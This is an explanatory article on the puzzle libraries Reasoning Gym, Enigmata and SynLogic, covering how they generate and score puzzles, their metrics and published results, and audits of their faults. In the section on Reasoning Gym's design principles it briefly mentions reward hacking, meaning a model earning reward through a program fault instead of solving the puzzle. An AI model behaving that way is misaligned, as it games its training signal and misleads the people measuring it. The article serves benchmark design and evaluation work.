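# Puzzle generator libraries used both to train and to test language models: Reasoning Gym, Enigmata and SynLogic

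## What a puzzle generator library does, and why it is used for both training and testing

A puzzle generator library is a collection of programs that produce logic and reasoning puzzles and score the answers. People who build or study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these libraries for training and testing. To train a model, they have it attempt puzzles, and a training procedure adjusts the model according to its scores. They also use the puzzles as a benchmark, a set of questions with a scoring rule for comparing models. Three open-source libraries of this kind, Reasoning Gym, Enigmata and SynLogic, appeared in May 2025, and their makers offered each for both purposes.

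Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, describe a library with over 100 kinds of puzzle, from algebra and graph problems to Sudoku and Rubik's cube. Each kind is a *task*, and a single puzzle is an *instance*. Each task has a *generator*, a program that makes instances, and a *verifier*, a program that scores answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, use symbols to describe the same structure for their own suite of 400 tasks, which they call environments. They write a task as a triple E = (I, P, R), where I is a text template, P is the generator and R is the verifier. The generator draws parameters p at random at difficulty d. Filling the template with p gives the prompt I_p that the model receives, and the verifier returns a number, R_p(o), for any output o.

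### One Countdown puzzle, from seed to score

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few given numbers, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to reach a target.

To make a Countdown instance, the user first chooses the *difficulty settings*: how many numbers the puzzle contains, how large they may be, and the range in which the target must fall. For example, the user might choose four numbers between 1 and 100 and a target between 10 and 100. The user also supplies a *seed*, a whole number such as 42. The computer calculates its "random" choices from the seed, so the same seed and settings give the same instance on any machine, as long as the code hasn't changed. This makes a puzzle easy to share. In *Fix(reasoning_gym/games/countdown): Resolve SymPy parsing conflict for 10+ input numbers*, asaberui1 (2025) reported a fault in Reasoning Gym's Countdown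 generator. The accompanying test used seed 42 and eleven numbers, so anyone could reproduce the failure by running it on the old code.

The generator starts from a solution. It draws four numbers, say 4, 19, 40 and 7, joins them into a random expression, say 7 × 19 + 4 − 40, and uses its value, 97, as the target. Every instance therefore has at least one solution, and the program never has to search for it. Sudoku puzzles can be made in the same way. In the suite that Zeng and colleagues built, the generator blanks out cells in a completed grid and the verifier checks answers against the rules, so neither program needs to be able to solve a Sudoku.

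Next the generator fills in the template to produce the prompt, which requires an expression that equals 97, uses each of 4, 19, 40 and 7 exactly once, and contains no equals sign. The library stores the generator's own expression, which the model doesn't see, along with the numbers and the target.

Suppose the model answers 40 + 19 × (7 − 4). This differs from the stored expression but is correct, because it equals 97. The library's package description, *Reasoning Gym*, lists Countdown among the tasks with many correct solutions, and a verifier that only compared the answer with the stored text would mark this one wrong. The verifier has to calculate the value and also check which numbers were used. The expression 4 × 19 + 7 × 3 also equals 97, but it must fail because it leaves out the 40 and uses a 3 that was not supplied.

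The scores a verifier returns are a matter of convention. In TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, the default Countdown reward is 1.0 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a wrong one inside the right answer tags, and 0 for anything else. TorchRL's version also lets the player leave numbers unused, so it can accept an answer that another Countdown program would reject.

Each difficulty setting covers a range of puzzles. For Countdown, Stojanovski and colleagues use four to six numbers and targets from 100 to 999 in the easy setting, and three to nine numbers and targets from 100 to 1,000 in the hard setting, so some "hard" puzzles contain fewer numbers than any easy one. A score at the hard setting is an average that depends on the mix of puzzles.

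One answer to one instance is thin evidence in any case, because a language model samples its output and may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Evaluators therefore take N instances and sample k answers to each. If c_i of the k answers to instance i are correct, the two usual summaries are:

- avg@k = (1/N) × Σ (c_i / k), the average share of answers that are correct;
- pass@k = (1/N) × (number of instances with c_i ≥ 1), the share of instances with at least one correct answer.

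If a model answers three puzzle instances four times each and gets 4, 1 and 0 answers right, its avg@4 is 5/12, or about 42%, and its pass@4 is 2/3, or about 67%. The gap can be much wider when a task has few possible answers. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the player must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. With two characters, as in Reasoning Gym's easy setting, there are only four possible answers. A program that guessed at random would have an expected avg@8 of 25% and pass@8 of about 90%.

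### The same score as a reward and as a mark

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program such as the Countdown verifier. The model samples answers, the verifier scores them, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to supply worked solutions. Group-based methods, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the best known, compare several answers to the same prompt. Stojanovski and colleagues' example configuration samples eight answers per prompt, and in their experiments a correct answer earns 1.0 and proper formatting another 0.2. If all eight answers are well formatted and two are correct, those two earn 1.2 each and the other six earn 0.2 each. The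 group's mean is then 0.45, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards, and the update makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens when a puzzle is far too hard or far too easy. Zeng and colleagues discard such prompts and sample others. Once the model gets 90% of its answers right at the hardest level in use, they also have the generator start producing puzzles one level harder. Being able to adjust difficulty during training is a large part of the appeal of generators, since a fixed list of questions does not permit it.

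An evaluator can use the same programs to test a model. The model answers the puzzles and the verifier scores the answers, but the model's parameters are not updated. For example, *ReasoningGymEnv*, a wrapper that connects Reasoning Gym to another training framework, has a function that converts one Reasoning Gym dataset into two sets of puzzles, one for training and one for evaluation, according to its documentation.

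The reward used in training can differ from the test score. Stojanovski and colleagues plot the total reward, including the part for formatting, in their training curves, but count only correctness in their results tables. They attribute part of the sharp early rise in those curves to the model learning the format, so a reader who mistook a curve for a test result would overestimate how well the model had learned to solve puzzles by that point.

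### Why fixed question sets pushed people towards generators

The more familiar way to test a model is with a fixed set of questions, such as GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. Once a set is public, people copy its questions and answers into web pages, code repositories and other datasets, and developers gather training text from the same places. A model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out, and the score is the same either way. Stojanovski and colleagues give this as a reason for building their library, and criticise benchmarks that are fixed in size, quickly memorised or too noisy. They do not measure how much any particular benchmark has leaked.

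A fixed collection of questions also stops being useful as a test once the best models answer nearly all of it correctly, whereas the owner of a generator can raise the difficulty settings. A fixed collection loses its value as training material once the model has learned what it can from the questions. Zeng and colleagues argue that gains from reinforcement learning increasingly level off on finite data, and that replacing the data is expensive. They estimate that DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to produce.

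A generator addresses both complaints, so the same library can be used for training and testing. Stojanovski and colleagues go too far, taken literally, when they claim that their approach "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two generated instances are identical. In one of their tasks, the model must add the missing queens to a chessboard so that it holds eight, none attacking another. There are 92 solutions to the full problem, and at the hard setting the generator removes four to six queens, which allows at most 14,168 different boards. A set of 20,000 such puzzles, the total size of the training set in their example configuration, must therefore contain repeats. The claim is much closer to true for Countdown, which has wide ranges of numbers and targets.

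### The precedent in game-playing agents

Researchers who train programs to play video games faced the memorisation problem earlier. Their standard benchmark was a collection of Atari games in which a program repeatedly meets nearly the same situations, so a high score could reflect either skill or a memorised route. In response, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which generators produce the levels, as a puzzle generator produces instances of a task.

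Cobbe and colleagues measure generalisation by training an agent on a fixed set of generated levels, 500 by default or 200 at the easy setting, and then testing it on unseen levels from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the difference between its results on the training levels and on the new ones. To find out how many levels an agent needs, they varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, agents overfitted small training sets badly, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the suite, reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could generalise at all.

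In a second experiment, closer to the old way of testing, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each success led to the next level, and any failure ended the run. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. But when they were tested with the order randomized, they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

The gap between training and test scores can mislead on its own, because an agent that has learned nothing also has no gap. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes comparing both scores with that of an agent that acts at random. In the Procgen game Heist, under a small training budget, his agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play,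 but did not change the score on unseen levels. A random baseline is just as useful for puzzles with four possible answers.

Procgen uses a *same-generator test*, in which the test instances are new but come from a generator that also supplied the training instances. This is only one way to hold something back from training. It suited Cobbe and colleagues, who wanted to know whether an agent trained on a game had learned that game. People who quote a language model's score on a puzzle library usually want to know something broader, because few people care about Countdown for its own sake. Stojanovski and colleagues, for example, hope to see "genuine reasoning improvements, and not dataset familiarity".

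A model can learn patterns specific to a generator without having seen any of the test instances. Suppose a Countdown generator builds its expressions mostly from additions and subtractions. There are only sixteen ways to put a plus or a minus in front of four numbers, so a model that learns to try those first will do well on new puzzles, but this habit may not help much on other tasks. Generating new instances stops a model from reciting answers, but it may not stop developers from training the model for the test.

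## How Reasoning Gym, Enigmata and SynLogic make, grade and divide their puzzles

All three libraries pair generators with verifiers, but they separate training from testing in different ways. Reasoning Gym publishes settings, and each user generates their own test. Enigmata has a fixed test set that anyone can download. SynLogic has two training sets, each with a small validation split. These differences affect how easily a developer could have trained on the test puzzles, and whether two scores with the same name come from the same puzzles.

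### Reasoning Gym: settings instead of a test set

Stojanovski and colleagues presented Reasoning Gym at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They list 102 tasks in ten categories. The largest category, algorithms, has 32 tasks, such as sorting numbers or rotating a matrix. Games have 18 tasks and cognition has 14, some of them modelled on ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. The rest are arithmetic (11), logic (7), algebra (6), graphs (6), geometry (4), code (2) and induction (2). If every task counts equally, algorithms make up nearly one-third of an overall score and code only 2%.

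The library has three design principles. A program must be able to check every answer without human judgement. Each task should have a large solution space, so that a general method works better than overfitting and there are fewer opportunities for reward hacking (earning reward through a fault in the program instead of solving the puzzle). Parameters must control the difficulty. Some tasks don't follow the second principle. The two-character knights-and-knaves puzzles have four possible answers, and a task called acre has three, since the model only has to say whether a light will be on, off or undetermined. A program that guessed at random on acre would be right a third of the time.

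Stojanovski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of parameter. Difficulty parameters include the number of nodes in a graph and the length of a word. Structural parameters determine basic properties of the problem, such as the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change the presentation, such as the names or the number format, without affecting the difficulty.

One of their printed examples is a knights-and-knaves puzzle in which the truth-tellers are called "sages" and the liars "fools". Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that at least one of them is a sage. Riley is the sage, because if Zoey were telling the truth, Riley would be a fool who had said something true. Adding a third character would make the puzzle harder, but calling the sages knights would not change the reasoning. A model that does well with knights and badly with sages has therefore probably learned something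 about the wording rather than the logic.

Each puzzle comes with a record of its task and, usually, the settings used to generate it, so evaluators can report results by difficulty instead of as a single average. To test the effect of raising the difficulty during training, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards. They started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever the model's performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps.

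For testing, the Reasoning Gym paper has an appendix that gives an easy and a hard value for nearly every parameter. For example, the generator scrambles a 3×3×3 Rubik's cube with 3 to 10 moves in the easy setting and a 5×5×5 cube with 25 to 50 moves in the hard setting. The appendix doesn't list seeds, so two research groups that both report "Reasoning Gym, hard" may have used entirely different puzzles generated with the same settings. To make a score reproducible, an evaluator has to publish the seeds, the settings, the number of puzzles per task and the version of the code.

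The labels "easy" and "hard" are also unreliable for individual tasks. Six tasks are identical in the two lists, including the ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, which has 30 to 50 empty cells in both. The 4×4 version has 8 to 12 empty cells in the easy list and 6 to 10 in the hard one, so the "hard" puzzles tend to start with more clues. The quantum_lock task has difficulty 10 in the easy list and 5 in the hard one. For tasks like these, a difference between the easy and hard scores is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder problems.

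#### The 2025 results

Stojanovski and colleagues tested a range of models on the hard settings without first training them on the tasks. The reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored highest. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and xAI's Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. Among the general-purpose models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Google's Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so these early 2025 figures don't show what current models can do.

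The paper attributes the 22-point gap between o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick to RLVR, which it says "unlocks qualitatively different capabilities". That may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides RLVR, including their training data and how much they write before answering. A fairer test would compare one model before and after RLVR.

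Scores fell sharply between the easy and hard settings. These are the drops that the paper lists for the two strongest models:

- o3-mini: 71.9% in code, 33.8% in graphs, 33.1% in geometry and 25.6% in algorithms;
- DeepSeek-R1: 61.8% in code, 29.6% in graphs, 11.8% in geometry and 27.9% in algorithms.

The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative declines. If a model scored 80% on the easy code tasks, a drop of 71.9 points would leave it with about 8%, while a relative drop of 71.9% would leave it with about 22%. The code category, which has the steepest drop in the paper, contains only two tasks, so its result depends on how two generators behave at harder settings.

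Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to apply solution templates instead of robust strategies. Another explanation for at least some of the drop is that many of the hard puzzles are much longer. In one task, the model has to list the entries of a square matrix in spiral order. The matrix has at most 10 rows (100 entries) at the easy setting and 25 to 50 rows (up to 2,500 entries) at the hard setting.

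Suppose a model knows the method perfectly and copies each entry correctly 99.9% of the time. It would get the whole list right about 90% of the time with 100 entries, but only about 8% of the time with 2,500. Its accuracy would seem to collapse, even though it knows the method equally well in both cases. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would have to check where the errors occur in the wrong answers.

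### Enigmata: a fixed test of 4,758 puzzles

ByteDance Seed, an AI research group at the company that owns TikTok, led the work on Enigmata with researchers at four Chinese universities. The project has three parts: Enigmata-Data, which supplies training puzzles; Enigmata-Eval, the test set; and Enigmata-Model, a training recipe (Chen, He and colleagues, *Enigmata*, 2025).

The 36 tasks fall into seven categories. Ten are grid puzzles such as Sudoku, eight are sequential puzzles such as sliding tiles, and seven are search puzzles such as Minesweeper. The rest are four graph puzzles, three logic puzzles, two code-breaking puzzles and two arithmetic puzzles.

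According to the paper's abstract, each of Enigmata's 36 tasks has a generator that can produce unlimited examples, but according to the body of the paper, only 30 do. The other six draw on fixed pools of existing puzzles, including crosswords and a set of chess problems from BIG-bench, an older public benchmark. If a user asks for more puzzles than a pool contains, the program returns the whole pool and stops. Because these puzzles existed before Enigmata, a model may already have been trained on some of them, as can happen with any fixed set of questions.

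All 36 tasks have a verifier, which marks an answer as right or wrong. Chen and colleagues checked the verifiers by hand, but later users found faults in some of them.

#### How Enigmata sets its difficulty levels

For each task with a generator, Chen and colleagues identified the variables that make it harder. In Binario, where the player fills a grid with zeros and ones, these include the size of the grid and the number of blank cells. They then measured how often a model solved puzzles at different values of these variables, and used the results to define easy, medium and hard levels.

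Their measure was pass@k, but they calculated it in a more refined way than by sampling k answers and checking for a success. They sampled n = 200 answers to each puzzle, counted the correct ones, c, and worked out how likely a random group of k answers would be to contain at least one of them:

pass@k = average over puzzles of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no correct answer. If a model solves a puzzle in 2 of its 200 attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@10 is about 10% and its pass@100 is about 75%. Chen and colleagues used all three values of k. The larger values help distinguish a puzzle that a model solves occasionally from one it never solves, which pass@1 hardly does.

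Some of the tasks with fixed pools have no difficulty variables to adjust. For the chess problems, difficulty is a model's pass rate, so a "hard" problem is one that the model usually got wrong. The ranking might differ with another model.

The levels also don't match from one task to another, so an "easy" sliding puzzle may well be harder than a "hard" puzzle in Game24, an arithmetic task like Countdown with 24 as the target. When Chen and colleagues assembled puzzles for reinforcement learning, they left out Game24 because it was too simple, and six other tasks, including the eight-tile and fifteen-tile sliding puzzles, because they were too difficult.

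#### What the fixed test set contains

For Enigmata-Eval, Chen and colleagues aimed for 50 puzzles at each of the three levels for each of the 36 tasks, or 5,400 in total. They ended up with 4,758 because some generators produced fewer than 50 puzzles at a level and some of the pools were too small. They say they kept the training and test puzzles strictly separate.

Separating puzzles this way prevents the same puzzle from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it allows very similar ones. One Enigmata task is 4×4 Sudoku, which has only 288 possible completed grids. The training mixture contains 400 puzzles per task. If the generator picks completed grids at random before blanking out cells, 400 puzzles will cover about three-quarters of the 288. Most of the test puzzles would then share a solution with some training puzzle, though with different cells blank. This matters much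 less for 9×9 Sudoku, which has far more possible grids.

Because the set is fixed, researchers can test a new model on the same 4,758 puzzles and compare its score with earlier results. Chen and colleagues had each model answer every puzzle four times and averaged the results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 65.1% and o3-mini scored 59.9%, both at their high reasoning setting, compared with 54.9% for o1 and 49.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

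The overall figure still depends on the mix of tasks. At its high setting, o4-mini scored 97.0% on code-breaking and 93.3% on arithmetic, but 34.0% on sequential puzzles. The plain average of its seven category scores is 72.0%, about seven points above its overall score, because its two best categories contain only four of the 36 tasks. Those two categories already had little room for improvement when Enigmata came out.

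Papers have not always used the full set. *SAT-RL* (2026), a paper on training models with the help of logic solvers, uses an Enigmata test set of 1,901 instances. Most tasks in it have 60 puzzles, but one has only 19, and there are more hard puzzles (699) than easy ones (560). *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrected a number of faults in Enigmata-Eval, removed the crosswords, and then sampled a test set of 998 instances from 35 tasks. Readers can't compare scores from either paper directly with the 2025 figures, though the scores themselves may be sound. Anyone who quotes an Enigmata score should also give the number of instances and the version.

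A public test set can also leak into other developers' training data. The project page, ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata*, links to the download, and the separation that Chen and colleagues describe covers only their own training data. For the 30 tasks that have a generator, an evaluator can check for leakage by making new puzzles at the same settings and seeing whether a model does noticeably worse on them than on the published ones. The six tasks with fixed pools don't allow this check.

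### SynLogic: difficulty set by other models

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company MiniMax and two universities in Hong Kong, describes a library of 35 logic tasks. The team wrote generators for 33 of them and took the data for the other two, ARC-AGI and zebra puzzles, from existing sources. In a zebra puzzle, the player uses clues to match people with their attributes.

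Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Choose the tasks. Some were well-known puzzles such as Sudoku, while others came from existing benchmarks, most of whose makers hadn't released their generators.
2. Identify the parameters that control difficulty in each task, such as the size of a Sudoku grid.
3. Write a generator that follows the rules of the puzzle, and check automatically that each instance is correct and solvable.
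4. Find a suitable range for the difficulty parameters.
5. Turn each instance into a prompt in ordinary language, using a template for the task.
6. Write a verifier for the task.

The fourth step sets SynLogic apart. Liu and colleagues used other models to set upper and lower limits on difficulty, so that the puzzles would be neither too easy nor too hard. The upper limit is the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini has a pass@10 above zero. The lower limit is the easiest setting at which chat models, which answer without long reasoning, have a pass rate between 0 and 0.5.

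A hypothetical puzzle on a square grid has size as its only parameter. A chat model solves 80% of the puzzles at size 4 and 30% at size 5. DeepSeek-R1 solves an occasional puzzle at size 9, but neither it nor o3-mini solves any at size 10. The range for this task would be sizes 5 to 9.

The upper limit is loose because a pass@10 above zero requires only one success, which becomes more likely as the experimenter tries more puzzles. If DeepSeek-R1 has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, ten attempts at one puzzle will produce a success about 10% of the time, and ten attempts at each of 20 puzzles will produce at least one about 87% of the time. A setting can therefore fall within the limit even though the model fails at it 99 times out of 100. The rule also helps show that a task works, since it can't be completely broken at a setting where one of these models has solved at least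 one puzzle.

#### The Easy and Hard sets

Liu and colleagues made the SynLogic-Hard dataset for a 32-billion-parameter model. It contains all 35 tasks and about 33,000 training instances. They also made a dataset for a 7-billion-parameter model, SynLogic-Easy, which has lower difficulty settings and about 16,000 training instances.

Even with lower settings, eight tasks, including Minesweeper and one that involves counting objects, were too hard for the smaller model. It still had zero accuracy on them after training, so Liu and colleagues removed them from the Easy set. That makes sense for training but is awkward for testing, because the Easy set now contains only tasks that this model could learn. The model scored 44.4% on the Easy validation split after training. Its average would have been about 34% if the eight tasks had stayed in and it had scored zero on them.

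Each validation split has 10 instances per task, which makes 350 for Hard and 270 for the 27 tasks that remain in Easy. Liu and colleagues sample eight answers to each instance and report the average score (avg@8). This reduces the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same puzzle, but it doesn't make up for having so few puzzles. With 10 puzzles, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for a single task can be as high as 16 percentage points. With Enigmata's 150 puzzles per task, it would be at most 4 points. The standard error of the overall Hard score is less than 3 points, so the splits are adequate for tracking overall progress during training. They can't show that a model has got better at Sudoku but worse at ciphers unless the changes are very large.

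The validation puzzles come from the same generators and difficulty ranges as the training puzzles, so they are a same-generator test for a model trained on SynLogic. Liu and colleagues also tested their models on separate logic and mathematics benchmarks, although several SynLogic tasks are modelled on tasks in the logic benchmarks.

#### A reward with no partial credit

The reward in SynLogic is either 1 or 0. A response earns 1 only if it puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags and the answer is also correct:

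R(o) = 1 if format(o) and correct(o) are both true, and 0 otherwise.

In the Reasoning Gym experiments, by contrast, a correctly formatted wrong answer still earned 0.2. Under the stricter rule, a model gets no reward for using the tags correctly if its answer is wrong. However, an untrained model that rarely uses the tags will earn almost nothing at first, even on puzzles it can solve.

A combined rule also makes test scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 40% of the puzzles but uses the right tags only half the time, whether or not its answer is correct. Its score is 20%. If training teaches it only to use the tags every time, its score doubles to 40%. An evaluator who uses this rule should report how often responses had the right format before and after training, so that readers can see how much of a gain came from the tags.

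#### How quickly the difficulty dates

The top of SynLogic's difficulty range is the point where DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both released in January 2025, nearly always failed. That was a sensible limit for training a model with 32 billion parameters in May 2025. One of the stronger models of that size, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, scored 33.0% on the Hard validation split, and an ordinary Qwen model scored 12.0%. But a model much better than DeepSeek-R1 may solve most of the set, and its score then can't show how much harder the puzzles could have been.

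Enigmata's levels have the same problem, because they too reflect what models could do when Chen and colleagues tested them. Raising the settings creates a new test, which has no scores for older models until someone runs them on it.

### The three libraries side by side

| | Reasoning Gym | Enigmata | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Open-source developers | ByteDance Seed and four Chinese universities | MiniMax and two Hong Kong universities |
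| Number of tasks | 102 in ten categories | 36 in seven categories | 35 |
| Origin of the tasks | Generators for mathematics, algorithms, logic and games | 30 generators; 6 pools of existing puzzles | 33 generators, some modelled on benchmark tasks; 2 existing datasets |
| Difficulty control | Parameters for each task; an easy and a hard list | Three levels per task, based on pass@k | A range per task, with limits set by other models |
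| Verifier type | One program per task; a separate reward for format in training | One program per task; right or wrong | One program per task; 1 only if format and answer are both right |
| Training data released | Generators and example configurations | Generators and fixed pools | Generators and about 49,000 instances (33,000 Hard, 16,000 Easy) |
| Test set released | None; settings without seeds | Enigmata-Eval, 4,758 instances | Validation splits of 10 instances per task |

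The three libraries define "easy" differently. In Reasoning Gym it means a list of values that the makers chose, in Enigmata the lowest of three levels within a task, and in SynLogic a separate dataset with eight tasks missing. A model's "easy" score on one library therefore doesn't reliably predict its "easy" score on another.

The task lists also overlap a good deal. Sudoku and zebra puzzles appear in all three. Enigmata and SynLogic both include Minesweeper, Campsite (placing tents next to trees) and Skyscraper (working out building heights from what is visible at the edge of a grid). Reasoning Gym and SynLogic share Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, and cryptarithms, where letters stand for digits. The libraries use different programs, prompts and difficulty ranges, but the rules of the puzzles are largely the same. A developer who trains a model on SynLogic and tests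 it on Enigmata is therefore testing it on many of the same kinds of puzzle.

Zeng and colleagues kept the basic design in their later suite, but they raise the difficulty as the model in training succeeds, rather than relying on an outside model such as DeepSeek-R1 to decide what counts as hard. The training puzzles therefore don't become too easy as the model improves, but two models may finish training on puzzles of quite different difficulty, in which case their success rates during training are not comparable. To compare the models, an evaluator still has to give both the same puzzles, generated from a fixed set of tasks, settings and seeds.

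## Checking the generator and the verifier before trusting a score

Comparing two models on the same puzzles is fair only if the generator and the verifier work correctly. A generator can produce a puzzle that has no solution, and a verifier can mark a right answer wrong, but neither fault is visible in the final percentage.

Enigmata's faults are unusually well documented. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple corrected many of them while using Enigmata to test a method of training several models in parallel. An appendix to their paper, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, describes faulty verifiers in 13 tasks and mismatches between prompt and verifier in five, among other problems.

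This doesn't make Enigmata worse than the other two libraries. Users have reported faults in Reasoning Gym one at a time, but nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of Reasoning Gym or SynLogic. So the lack of known faults in SynLogic is weak evidence that its 35 verifiers are sound.

Anyone can audit a library in six steps, starting with the cheapest.

### 1. Run the stored solutions through the verifier

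Most generators store a solution with each puzzle, and the verifier should give that solution full marks. An auditor can test this on thousands of instances without using a language model. Stojanovski and colleagues run this check on a handful of puzzles in the opening example of Reasoning Gym's package description.

The verifier for Enigmata's magic-square task rejected 48.8% of the task's own reference answers. The player has to complete a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same total. Some solutions contain negative numbers, and the verifier rejected any answer that did. In two tasks about Hamiltonian paths (routes that visit every point in a network exactly once), the verifier never accepted the answer "no path", even when it was right.

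Sometimes the stored solution is at fault instead. Reasoning Gym's Countdown generator writes its expression with placeholders (x0, x1, x2, ...) and then replaces each one with a number. As asaberui1 found, this went wrong when a puzzle had enough numbers to need the placeholder x10. In the failing test, the program replaced x1 with 32, which also turned x10 into 320 instead of 93, so the stored expression came to 496 rather than the target of 269.

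The hard setting in the Reasoning Gym paper stops at nine numbers, so this fault can't have affected scores at that setting, and an auditor who tried only the published settings would have missed it. The check should cover every difficulty setting the user plans to use. The library's maintainers accepted asaberui1's correction in December 2025.

The auditor also needs to submit the right field to the verifier. *rg rubiks cube instruct 100k*, a set of Reasoning Gym puzzles on Hugging Face, includes a Rubik's cube puzzle whose answer field contains only "None". The record stores a working sequence of moves in a different field, "example_correct_answer". A script that submitted the answer field would report a fault that may not exist.

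If 300 stored solutions all pass, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail. Ten instances are far too few, because a fault that affects one puzzle in ten would go unnoticed 35% of the time. The script should also log crashes. Xu and colleagues score an answer 0 if the verifier crashes on it. This is reasonable for training, but it counts the verifier's crashes as the model's failures.

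### 2. Solve a sample with an independent program

If the stored solutions pass, the generator and the verifier are consistent, but they may share a mistake. The next step is to solve some of the puzzles with a separate program written from the rules in the prompt. For small puzzles, this program can try every possibility.

Enigmata's worst known generator fault was in the fifteen puzzle, a 4×4 tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Exactly half of all arrangements can't be solved. To find out whether a board is solvable, read it row by row, count the pairs of tiles in which the larger number comes first, and add the gap's row number, counting from 1 at the bottom. Sliding a tile never changes whether this total is odd or even. The solved board has a total of 1, so a board is solvable if its total is odd and unsolvable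 if it is even. For example, swapping tiles 14 and 15 on the solved board gives a total of 2, which makes it unsolvable.

The generator's own solvability test had two sign errors. Of the 6,024 boards that passed it, 3,070 (51%) were unsolvable, about what one would expect with no test at all.

Xu and colleagues replaced these boards with new ones, which they made by sliding tiles at random from the solved board so that every board has a solution. For boards up to 14 moves from the solved state, they confirmed the length of the shortest solution by exhaustive search. For harder boards, they used a search that skips moves that cannot lead to a short enough solution.

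An independent solver can also expose weak reference answers. In a car-painting task, Enigmata's reference answers came from a rule of thumb that doesn't always find the best solution, so a model could find a better solution than the one it had to match. In Minesweeper, the verifier compared each answer with an incomplete reference and often rejected correct answers that identified more mines than the reference did.

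Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search when producing the puzzles in *AutoLogi*. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to turn exam questions into open-ended logic puzzles and to write a verifier for each. Another program, also written by a model, then generated every possible arrangement and ran the verifier on each. This search found no valid arrangement for 23% of the 139 Chinese puzzles and 11% of the English ones. When a model added constraints to make the puzzles harder, about 30% of the additions left a puzzle with no solution.

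Their search is a good filter but not fully independent, because it uses the verifier to check each arrangement. It can detect a verifier that accepts nothing, but if the verifier accepts the wrong arrangements, the search will label the puzzle solvable and miss the fault.

### 3. Look for a second solution

Some verifiers accept only the stored answer, which is reliable if every puzzle has exactly one solution. The independent solver can test this by continuing to search after it finds the first solution. If it finds a second, the library needs either a verifier that checks answers against the puzzle's rules or a generator that excludes puzzles with more than one solution.

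Two of Enigmata's verifiers required an exact match where several answers were valid. One was for Light Up, a puzzle in which the player places lamps to illuminate a grid, and the other was for a navigation task in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues rewrote both to check answers directly against the rules.

This repair doesn't work when the puzzle is ambiguous. In a function-induction task, the model has to infer a function from example inputs and outputs. If 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4, the function could be doubling or squaring. Xu and colleagues removed 498 training instances and one validation instance with this kind of ambiguity.

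### 4. Look for duplicates, including partial ones

Xu and colleagues generated training data with Enigmata's official script and found 13,664 duplicates in it. After they removed these and made their other corrections, 161,213 training instances remained. A duplicate in a training set gives one puzzle extra weight, and in a test set it also makes the sample look larger than it is.

Comparing the text of puzzles easily finds exact duplicates, but it can miss a lot of overlap in their content. Enigmata's crosswords drew on a shared pool of clues, and 84.8% of the clue-answer pairs in the evaluation splits also appeared word for word in the training data. Two crosswords with different grids could therefore test the same memorised answers.

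Another defect in the crosswords was that a program had assembled them from the clues and filled the gaps with made-up letters. Even by a generous standard that accepts words as rare as one in 100 million, about 97% of the training crosswords contained at least one entry that wasn't a word. Xu and colleagues dropped the task, which left 35 tasks.

They also checked their new fifteen-puzzle boards for near-duplicates. No evaluation board is identical to a training board or one slide away from one. Each task needs its own definition of "nearly the same", so a general-purpose text comparison can't replace this check.

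### 5. Compare the rules in the prompt with the rules in the code

A model sees the prompt, while its score depends on the code. If the two differ, a model that follows its instructions can lose marks for doing so. Xu and colleagues rewrote the prompts for five tasks and generated their instances again:

- Countdown required every intermediate result to be a positive integer, but 27.2% of the reference solutions broke this rule.
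- Light Up didn't mention that every empty cell must be lit.
- The magic-square prompt didn't mention that all the numbers must be different, and without that rule a grid that contains the same number everywhere is a valid magic square.
- Minesweeper didn't make clear that the model had to identify every cell it could work out.
- Slant, a puzzle about drawing diagonal lines, described its diagonal symbols incorrectly.

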